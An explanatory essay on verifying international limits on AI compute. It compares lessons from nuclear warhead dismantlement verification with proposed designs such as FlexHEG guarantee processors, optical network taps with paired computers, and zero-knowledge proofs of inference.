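Nuclear arms control researchers have worked on this problem for much longer than AI researchers have. Past treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly counted missiles and bombers. A treaty that limited warheads themselves would need inspectors to confirm that an object in a sealed container is a real warhead before the owner dismantles it. A detector could confirm this from the object's radiation, but a full measurement would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design.

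An information barrier is a device that makes the full measurement, analyses it internally, and shows only a yes or no, for example with a green or red light. With the attribute method, the device checks a few agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than two kilograms of plutonium. With the template method, it compares the object with a warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. The template method is harder to cheat, but somebody has to store a secret template or guard the reference warhead.

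MacArthur, Hauck and Thron write in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that the system "needs to be trusted by both parties". Specialists use "certification" for the process of assuring the host that the device leaks nothing, even if it malfunctions, and "authentication" for the process of assuring the inspector that the light reflects a real measurement.

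The inspector and the host have conflicting demands. The inspector wants to open the device to authenticate it, preferably after the measurement, which is when the host most wants to keep it closed. Glaser says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that if the host builds the device and controls the room, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light". If the inspector builds it, the host may worry that it stores the measurement or hides data in the delay before the light comes on.

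### What the trials achieved

Field Test 34, an American trial in 1967, showed that inspectors make more mistakes when they can't look closely. The inspectors were shown 40 real nuclear weapons and 32 fakes. With the least access, they judged fewer than half correctly, whereas calling every object genuine would have been correct 56% of the time. With the most access, they were right about 80% of the time, but they also saw more classified information. In a separate part of the test, the hosts tried to cheat in 80 measurements of plutonium and uranium, and the inspectors caught at most three attempts.

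In 1989, Soviet officials let American scientists measure a missile warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava* without any barrier. The measurement detected weapons materials and apparently revealed no design secrets. But Anderson and colleagues mention that some people have suggested the object was not a warhead, and the measurement alone could not settle whether it was.

Work on information barriers began at about this time. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held nearly 200 meetings on how to check plutonium from weapons. American laboratories showed a barrier to a Russian delegation in 2000. Russian scientists designed their own with American support, but did not demonstrate it until 2009, when they used several kilograms of plutonium instead of a warhead. A Chinese institute completed a similar device in 2011. So at least three rival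 nuclear powers could build an information barrier, but none of this work showed that any of them would rely on one in another's weapons facility.

Britain and Norway started a joint project in 2007, the first on warhead dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They reversed roles for the exercise, with Norway playing the nuclear power and Britain the inspector. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported that they held the first field test of two jointly designed information barriers in June 2009, at a mock dismantling facility in Norway. According to Hoibraten (2011), the project needed an information barrier to protect national security and to respect the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear powers from helping other states build nuclear weapons. The first version of the barrier looked for cobalt-60, a substitute for weapons material that reveals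 nothing about a weapon. A later version checks whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium is above an agreed threshold, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* (2015).

Joint design was an advance because each side knew what every part was for. But Britain and Norway are allies, and neither was trying to sabotage the device.

Even allies can disagree over who checks inspection equipment. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how American and British teams played two fictional nuclear powers in 2010 and 2011 and negotiated which instruments to use. The inspectors did not expect to have to justify their tests or their reasons for rejecting a device, but the hosts expected an equal say because a badly run test might make them look guilty. The Federation of American Scientists'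 *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes the finding that the inspectors saw the hosts' requests as "intrusive and controlling", while the hosts began to doubt the inspectors' sincerity. An AI agreement should therefore settle in advance who may test each device and who may reject it.

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, conclude that thirty years of work produced no system that satisfied both sides, and they blame distrust of the electronics. According to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), the absence of backdoors in an electronic barrier "may never be satisfactorily proven". Kowitt and colleagues agree that inspectors currently cannot rule out undeclared logic among a chip's millions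 of transistors. Warhead verification therefore has no accepted method for proving an electronic device safe, even though it needs only one bit of output.

### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser chose a processor simple enough to examine. They built a barrier from an Apple IIe home computer, whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors.

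Its age is an advantage too. A saboteur in the 1970s would have had to plant a backdoor for a warhead detector that nobody had designed yet, and hope that nobody found it for more than forty years. The processor's slow speed and the program's small size, about 4,000 bytes, would also leave little room to hide malicious code.

The device sorts about 262,000 gamma rays by energy into 12 groups and compares them with the template:

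χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

where *M*ᵢ is the measured count in group *i* and *T*ᵢ is the template's. If the template has 10,000 gamma rays in a group and the device counts 10,300, that group adds 300² / 10,000 = 9 to the total. Random variation alone would add about 1 per group. A total above an agreed limit, which the researchers set at 100, means that the object fails.

Cobalt-60 served as the genuine object, and the fake was made by adding a weak caesium-137 source. In 150 measurements of each, the totals did not overlap. A measurement would take two to three minutes at the radiation levels expected in an inspection.

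This shows that a very old processor can do the job, but it doesn't yet show that both sides could trust the whole machine. A host could put a modern chip in an old chip's package, so the researchers suggest X-raying the processor or confirming its age. They also had to add newer parts, including a converter that turns the detector's signal into numbers.

Kowitt and colleagues went further and removed the processor. Their barrier has about 500 electrical components, such as resistors and individual transistors, most of them cheap and common. Inspectors can X-ray or cut open each one. Only 15 of the components handle the raw signal that might contain secrets.

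The device sends neutrons through the object, and the circuit counts only those that reach the detector within two agreed periods. Slower neutrons arrive later, so each period corresponds to a different range of speeds. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons in one of these ranges but not the other. The ratio of the two count rates was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of about six standard deviations. The host adds a uranium foil of secret thickness to every measurement to stop inspectors from working out the object's composition from the ratio.

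Their tests used simple uranium plates, and they have not tested fakes that have the right material in the wrong shape. They acknowledge that a supplier could still tamper with a component, and that inspectors would have to check the detector and power supply as well. But a laboratory could work on these problems with ordinary equipment, which is a big improvement on searching a modern chip.

Another approach avoids recording the secret. The host loads each detector with the negative of the expected image, so a genuine warhead cancels it and leaves only random noise. But the host must prepare the detectors in secret. A Sandia physicist told R&D World that when inspectors lose control of so much of the measurement, "it becomes difficult to trust its authenticity". Sandia National Laboratories (2015) reviewed the idea and saw value in choosing the equipment at the last minute. A host that had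 prepared one detector to suit a fake would then not know whether the inspectors would use it on the fake or the reference warhead.

### When the inspectors are corrupt

Good instruments don't help if the inspector lies about what they show. In 2005, US Senate investigators presented evidence that Iraq had paid more than $100,000 to an inspector who checked its oil exports for the United Nations, so that a tanker could load extra oil. A government could offer an inspector far more to overlook a hall full of AI chips.

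Inspectors may also be afraid, since some would live in A's country for months under surveillance by its security services. In 2019, Iran briefly prevented an IAEA inspector from leaving the country, alleging that she had tested positive for explosives, which the agency disputed.

A's main fear is espionage. In 1999, The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for planting equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The inspectors had left Iraq the previous December, and their organisation never returned. The UN replaced it with one that paid its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. This gave governments less control over inspectors, but intelligence services could still recruit them.

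The simplest defense against bribery is a two-person rule, which bars inspectors from working alone. Suppose one inspector in five would accept a bribe and the rest would report it. A would have an 80% chance of being exposed if it approached one inspector at random, and a 96% chance if it needed to bribe two. In practice the chance could be lower, because A would look for people with debts or secrets, and some honest inspectors might keep quiet about an offer. Two inspectors from the same agency may also answer to the same corrupt superior. Assigning inspectors at random and at short notice would help, because A would not know whom to bribe.

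Inspectors of different nationalities are less likely to share a loyalty. Cankaya suggests the prover could insist on inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch each other. For example, each team could include one inspector from B, whom A would find hard to recruit, and one from a neutral state, who could object if B's inspector began to spy. A's own staff would accompany both.

Finding neutral experts would be difficult. Many of the people who understand advanced chips work in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and China might not consider any of them neutral. A neutral inspector with less expertise might not recognise a spying device or a server that differed from the agreed design. States can also abuse their right to reject inspectors. In 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors.

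Rules also cannot stop inspectors from remembering what they see. An engineer who walks through A's data centre may learn how A cools its racks and connects its chips. Britain considered giving "privileged inspectors" access to classified information about warheads, but decided that this was incompatible with national security.

Hosts often insist on supplying the tools as well. The British programme assumed that all equipment near a warhead would have to come from the host, for safety around explosives. A could make a similar argument about electrical safety in a data centre. One remedy is duplicate equipment. A and B each supply a device to make the same measurement, and the object passes only if both show green. B's device would never leave the room, and A could destroy it afterwards. A false green light from A's device would not be enough to pass the object. However, if the devices disagreed,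 neither side could easily prove whose was wrong, and B's device might still leak data by radio before A destroyed it.

### From warheads to data centres

Kowitt and colleagues point out that no state has yet tried, under an arms control agreement, to confirm that another state has dismantled its warheads. Work on warhead verification therefore offers prototypes and exercises, but no working system that an AI agreement could copy.

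Data centres are in some ways easier to inspect than warheads. A can spare a few hundred AI chips for B's inspectors to take home and cut open, whereas no nuclear power would let a rival do that with a warhead. Inspectors can choose the chips from working racks, much as they would choose a reference warhead from a deployed missile. A would have to erase the chips' memory first, and the treaty body would remove them from the register because B's laboratory might extract their keys. Small violations also matter less, since a few hidden chips are much less dangerous than a few hidden warheads.

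Showing that something is absent is easier still. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026, inspectors could use neutron measurements to confirm that an object was non-nuclear, as declared (Glaser, 2023). Such a measurement needs no information barrier if the object isn't secret. Inspectors could also confirm that a building declared free of AI chips contained none, provided that A let them into every room. A may be reluctant to do so, since Harack and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and militaries to use AI for secret work.

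Finding out what the chips compute is the hard part. An AI chip may switch from a permitted task to a forbidden one in seconds, and both may look much the same from outside. A warhead is easier to inspect because its radiation changes little from day to day and a simple detector can measure it in minutes.

A 6502 could not keep up with the data from AI workloads. Even if it processed one byte every clock cycle, which it can't, it would handle only a million bytes a second. A single 400-gigabit network cable, a common type in AI data centres, can carry 50,000 times as much. A barrier that analysed AI workloads directly would therefore need modern chips, which warhead researchers could not get both sides to trust.

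Simple circuits could still be useful for some checks. A device like the one Kowitt and colleagues built could compare the electric current entering a hall with an agreed limit and switch on a red light if the current exceeded it. Inspectors could use it to check A's claim that a hall was idle, as long as they had also traced the power cables and found no others supplying the hall.

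## Designs that need no chip trusted by both sides

Checking what AI chips compute takes a modern processor, and rival states have no good reason to trust each other's. The designers of FlexHEGs want to solve this by building one device so open and so closely watched that every state could trust it. Cankaya thinks this is almost impossible between rivals and proposes that each state rely only on its own processors.

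### One device for everyone

A FlexHEG would put an AI chip and a guarantee processor in the same tamper-proof enclosure. The strongest design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* is an interlock, in which everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so B doesn't have to rely on the AI chip's own report. The guarantee processor also encrypts outgoing data and controls which other chips get the key, so it can identify which chips are working together. If 1,000 chips trained a model, their guarantee processors could add up the calculations and sign a statement that the total was below an agreed limit, without revealing the total.

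Petrie and colleagues would also let the device enforce rules. A guarantee processor could block forbidden jobs and stop its AI chip unless a firmware update arrived about every three months. But whoever signed the updates could shut down A's data centres by withholding one. Requiring signatures from several major states would involve the same trade-off as it does for keys.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes most of what would have to be true before rivals could rely on such a device:

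- Experts from every side have reviewed the design and the reason for each choice. Some states may insist on designing a new device together, partly because of suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened earlier encryption standards.
- The factory can make only the approved design. Its machines might need permission from an international representative to make anything else, and someone from each major bloc would always be present.
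- Nobody can predict where a particular device will go, because the factory assigns devices to testing sites and customers at random.
- The enclosure can withstand an attack by a state, or guards and cameras make up for its weaknesses.
- A register lists chip factories, AI chips and data centres, so that A cannot secretly build a data centre from ordinary chips.

The proposal also includes testing about one in 1,000 finished devices, partly by taking some apart. This would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one altered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 1% chance if there were ten. A single altered device may be enough to steal a powerful model.

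If the states couldn't agree on one processor, each bloc could supply its own, built to the same specification. Data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the component that compares the outputs. The blocs might each build an enclosure and put one inside the other. A malicious processor could also shut down the AI chip at any time by producing a different output. Adding a third processor and using a majority vote would reduce that risk.

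FlexHEG's designers admit that it is ambitious. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but *Technical Options* estimates that hardware built into AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development. A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would therefore finish between 2030 and 2034. Replacing the network card in existing servers with a guarantee processor would be faster. The processor would have access to the data that passes between servers and could also read the AI chip's memory directly, though a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify what it reads there. The designers guess that operators would normally accept a cost increase of 1% to 2%, or up to 20% if governments were strongly committed.

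They answer doubts about security by pointing out that an imperfect device could still add to the evidence from inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. That is reasonable, but B would be relying on the other evidence wherever the device was weak.

### Recording everything and revealing only hashes

Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rivals can both trust. His design leaves A's AI chips as they are and watches the cables instead. A's servers would have no connection to the outside except through network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. B supplies the taps, which work continuously:

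1. A customer's request enters the servers through an optical fibre, and the answer leaves the same way.
2. The tap hashes small groups of data packets without interpreting their contents.
3. It sends only the hashes to B, through a fibre that also gives A an exact copy.
4. A computes the same hashes from its own recording of the traffic. If they match, A knows that the tap sent nothing else in the data.
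5. A keeps the recording, along with a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.

B now has a record that A cannot change but that reveals nothing about A's models or customers. To check part of it, the states use a sealed room in A's data centre with at least three small groups of computers. A trusts one group, B trusts another, and a third party trusts a third.

1. B chooses some hashes at random and sends its choice into the room through a one-way link.
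2. A supplies the recorded traffic and the details needed to repeat the calculation.
3. Each group of computers hashes the traffic and confirms that it matches the record.
4. Each group repeats the calculation and checks whether the work was allowed.
5. The groups compare their conclusions, and the room releases a result only if they agree.

The result would normally show little more than that B's sample was clean. If A can't produce the recording, it fails the check outright. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, or the computers' results don't match, the states investigate.

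Each side therefore relies on its own computer, B to block approval of forbidden jobs and A to prevent the release of secrets. But A could also block a damaging verdict by making its computer disagree and calling the disagreement a fault. The third computer would help show which of the other two was wrong. B could also misuse disagreement by making its computer err deliberately. Each such error would leak one bit, because B would see that no result appeared. Cankaya proposes that the states agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate.

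The most demanding calculations could run on fast AI chips that nobody trusts. B's own small computer would give such a chip the recorded inputs but withhold A's claimed output, then compare the chip's output with A's. Without A's output, a rigged chip cannot fake a match. However, A supplied the inputs and could have hidden the output in them for a rigged chip to find.

### Why glass is easier to check than logic

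Both sides still have to trust the parts that determine who sees which signal. Cankaya wants to build these from optical components without any logic, mainly splitters. In the simplest type of splitter, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that some of the light from one enters the other. One output can go to A and the other to B, and neither side can alter what the other receives.

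A splitter has no memory or transistors, so unlike a chip, it cannot behave normally for years and then respond to a secret number. Inspectors can look at the glass under a microscope, shine light through it and measure what comes out. They would also have to test other colours of light and check that nobody had hidden a chip in the casing. If the states wanted to cut some splitters open, technicians could swap in spares without stopping the data centre.

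One-way links are similarly simple. One end has a laser but no light detector, and the other has a detector but no laser. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, adds further protection. A can attach splitters on both sides to confirm that no light is travelling backwards.

Glass does not stop B's tap from hiding a message in the exact timing or colour of its light. A would therefore pass the signal through its own forwarding device, which converts the light to electricity and then sends new light at times A chooses. B doesn't trust this device, so another splitter sends a copy of the device's output back to B's tap, which checks that the hashes are unchanged.

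Ordinary network traffic also has many places to hide data, such as the random numbers that computers choose when they open a connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes overwriting these with new random numbers. The two states would generate the new numbers together, much as in the joint-key scheme, because a state that chose them alone could use them to send messages. The paper describes its arrangement as placing the root of trust "in physics".

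This is true only of the paths the light takes. Turning light into bits and computing hashes still requires processors. Each side can trust its own, but B's tap would be in A's building, where A could attack the tap as it might attack an AI chip. The guards and sensors that Cankaya wants around the hardware would therefore have to protect the taps too.

A could also avoid the cables and send data by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such hidden channels below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry more than ten million characters of text a day, so A might still be able to secretly use approved models for forbidden purposes. In the sealed room, where B's computers handle A's secrets, leaking even a few bits could matter.

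### Whether the work can be repeated exactly

The checks in the sealed room depend on getting the same answer twice, which is difficult because AI chips round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. An AI chip adds millions of numbers in an order that depends on its hardware and software and on how many requests it handles at once. A tiny difference in a total can change a word in an answer, and every later word may then change.

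If B had to accept answers that were only approximately right, A could hide data in the differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that the rounding in these calculations is usually predictable. A would have to record the chip model, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips, and the number of requests in each batch. A would also have to avoid operations in which parallel processes add to the same number in whatever order they finish. With this information, Cankaya's program exactly reproduced the results of several kinds of Nvidia chip without using those chips, so B could repeat A's work on its own hardware.

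This answers the main objection for inference, which means running a finished model. But Cankaya's program is a slow prototype that he tested on a model with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Verification may not require repeating a calculation exactly. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes recording encrypted traffic and measuring how well an approved calculation predicts each word of a randomly chosen output. The better the prediction, the less room A has to hide the results of undeclared work.

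### Off-the-shelf parts and untested combinations

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya aims for his system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He says the taps can be simple because they only collect evidence and leave the complicated checks to other machines. His cost estimate assumes that the monitored cables carry at most about 100 times as much data as the customers' requests and answers. He lists the actual traffic of AI data centres as an open question.

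A would also have to store its recordings. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. Cankaya and colleagues note that each token (a word or part of a word) may be sent in a wrapper of about 200 bytes. If the average answer had 500 tokens, the answers alone would take up 1.7 petabytes a day, enough to fill almost 60 hard drives of 30 terabytes each.

Training is harder to monitor. The chips exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world, so the taps would have to surround the whole training cluster or handle much faster cables inside it.

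Most of the parts already exist. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 commercial devices to record traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a few engineers could build a demonstration version of their device in a few months. But they want the device that overwrites hidden data to use simple, fixed circuits, and nobody has built one that does. Engineers also still have to show that splitters work reliably on the fastest links, and no state has tried to defeat the complete system. FlexHEG is equally unproven and also needs new hardware inside or beside every AI chip.

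### Replacing the sealed room with a proof

A zero-knowledge proof would let A convince B that a calculation was correct without showing B the data. B's computers would then never have to handle A's secrets, and the states would no longer need the sealed room. Cankaya treats this as a fallback to adopt if the technology becomes practical.

These proofs work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. AI models mostly multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose A claims that

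[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 51]

where a semicolon starts a new row. (The last number should be 50.) Instead of repeating the multiplication, B picks a random column, such as (2, 3). Multiplying it by the second matrix gives (28, 38), and multiplying that by the first gives (104, 236). Multiplying the random column by A's claimed answer gives (104, 239), so the claim is false.

Multiplying two 8,000-by-8,000 matrices in full takes 512 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while this check takes 192 million. A must commit to its answer before it learns the random column, or it could prepare a false answer that passes. Modern proof systems apply related checks to data that A has committed to but not revealed. They usually derive the random numbers by hashing A's commitments, so A can produce the whole proof without B's help.

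B would trust only its own checking program and public mathematical assumptions, mainly that hash functions are secure. A would trust its own software to hide its data. Neither side would have to trust the chips that produced the proof, because a faulty or malicious chip could not make a false statement pass the check.

### What proofs cost today

In a 2025 article for IFP, an American think tank, FlexHEG designers Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple wrote that such methods were still "egregiously expensive" for AI. Their overhead has since fallen a lot. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system called zkLLM. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a newer system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve.

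| System | Model | Time to make a proof | Size of proof | Hides the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 220 seconds for 24 passages of 1,024 tokens on one H100 | 19 MB | Yes |

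Proving everything would still be impractical. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long as processing the same text normally. At that rate, proving all the work of 100,000 chips would require at least seven million more chips.

Sampling makes the cost of proofs manageable, so the objection about expense is out of date for sampled inference. By the formula used earlier for altered chips, about 3,000 clean samples give B 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of A's work broke the rules. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents, so 3,000 would cost about $190. FlashProve could prove 3,000 passages on one H100 in less than eight hours.

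Sable does not hide the model, and Solberg estimates that it would reveal a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, or about a week at 3,000 proofs a day. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only the next token after a passage. Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it calculates total times from tests of separate operations instead of measuring complete training runs.

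*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a faster protocol that reveals more. The provider commits to every step of a calculation and then opens a few of them. Making the commitment takes about six milliseconds, but the provider has to show the checker some of the model's weights, which A would probably refuse to do.

### What a proof does not show

Sable and FlashProve prove calculations with whole numbers, while AI chips normally use the rounded arithmetic described above. Solberg found that Sable's whole-number version of a model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. B could therefore use such a proof to confirm the exact traffic that a tap had recorded only if A also ran the whole-number version for its customers. In principle, a proof could include Cankaya's simulation of the rounding, but nobody has yet made this work.

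Song's system instead proves randomly chosen steps of the original calculation and allows for rounding errors. This fits existing AI services better, but the standard settings allow a provider to replace almost half the tokens in every answer. Reducing that to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song designed it to catch companies that sell a cheaper model than they advertise, but B would need much stricter limits.

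A more basic gap would remain even if proofs took no computation to produce. Song writes that the proof is about possession of a valid record, "not about which GPU executed what". A could use its declared chips for a forbidden job, run the permitted job on a hidden machine, and produce a valid proof of the permitted job. Song replies that repeating the work later takes at least as much computation as doing it honestly. That protects a customer from a company trying to save money, but A may be willing to do the extra computation.

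B therefore still needs the taps. The proof would have to show that its data produce the hashes that B's tap recorded. This part should take little computing time, because Solberg has built a way to prove each step of a common hash function in a few millionths of a second.

Even then, B would know only that the traffic has a legitimate explanation. The chips might also have done secret work whose results never left the building. To detect this, Cankaya suggests comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done in that time. B could also have A fill the chips' memory with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces. If A had kept some memory free for a hidden job, it would have to fetch the missing data from another machine, and the delay might reveal the hidden job. Nobody has yet shown that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a data centre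 network.

### What each design still takes for granted

| Assumption | FlexHEG | Taps and paired computers | Taps and zero-knowledge proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply chain | All sides trust a jointly watched factory | Each side can make or obtain taps and computers it trusts | B can make or obtain taps and a computer for checking proofs |
| Wiring | Nothing reaches the AI chip without passing the guarantee processor | Every cable out of the servers has a tap | Every cable out of the servers has a tap |
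| Hidden machines | The register includes every relevant chip | B can find undeclared data centres by other means | B can find undeclared data centres by other means |
| Guarded premises | Guards watch the factory, and the data centre too if the enclosure is weak | Guards watch the servers, the taps and the sealed room | Guards watch the servers and the taps |
| Technical assumption | The enclosure resists a state, and those who sign updates behave properly | The computers have no flaw in common, and A's work is repeatable | The hash functions are secure, and the proof covers the arithmetic that A actually used |

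None of the designs can detect a data centre that B does not know about. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of Cankaya's draft, objected that the states would at least need a chip-tracking system that both trusted. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but left it out of his design because he expects the solution to be more political than technical. FlexHEG's designers include a register of chips, but it depends on inspectors having access to every advanced chip factory.

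FlexHEG concentrates trust in a shared design, factory and enclosure. If one of them fails, it may fail for every state at once. In Cankaya's system, each state trusts its own processors, but all the states must trust the glass, the cables and the people who guard them. These are easier to inspect than a chip, but they are spread across every monitored data centre and need watching for as long as the agreement lasts. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the sealed room, which is the most sensitive place to guard, but the states would still have to trust the rest of the system.

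Relying on one's own processors is also difficult. Cankaya writes that securing the supply chain for a tap's chips takes years and expensive infrastructure, even if only one government has to trust the result. The United States and China could each do it, probably with older and slower chips. Most other states have no suitable factory and would have to rely on another state's trusted computer. *International Security Applications* suggests that they could use a device with processors from two rival blocs if they believed the blocs would not collude.
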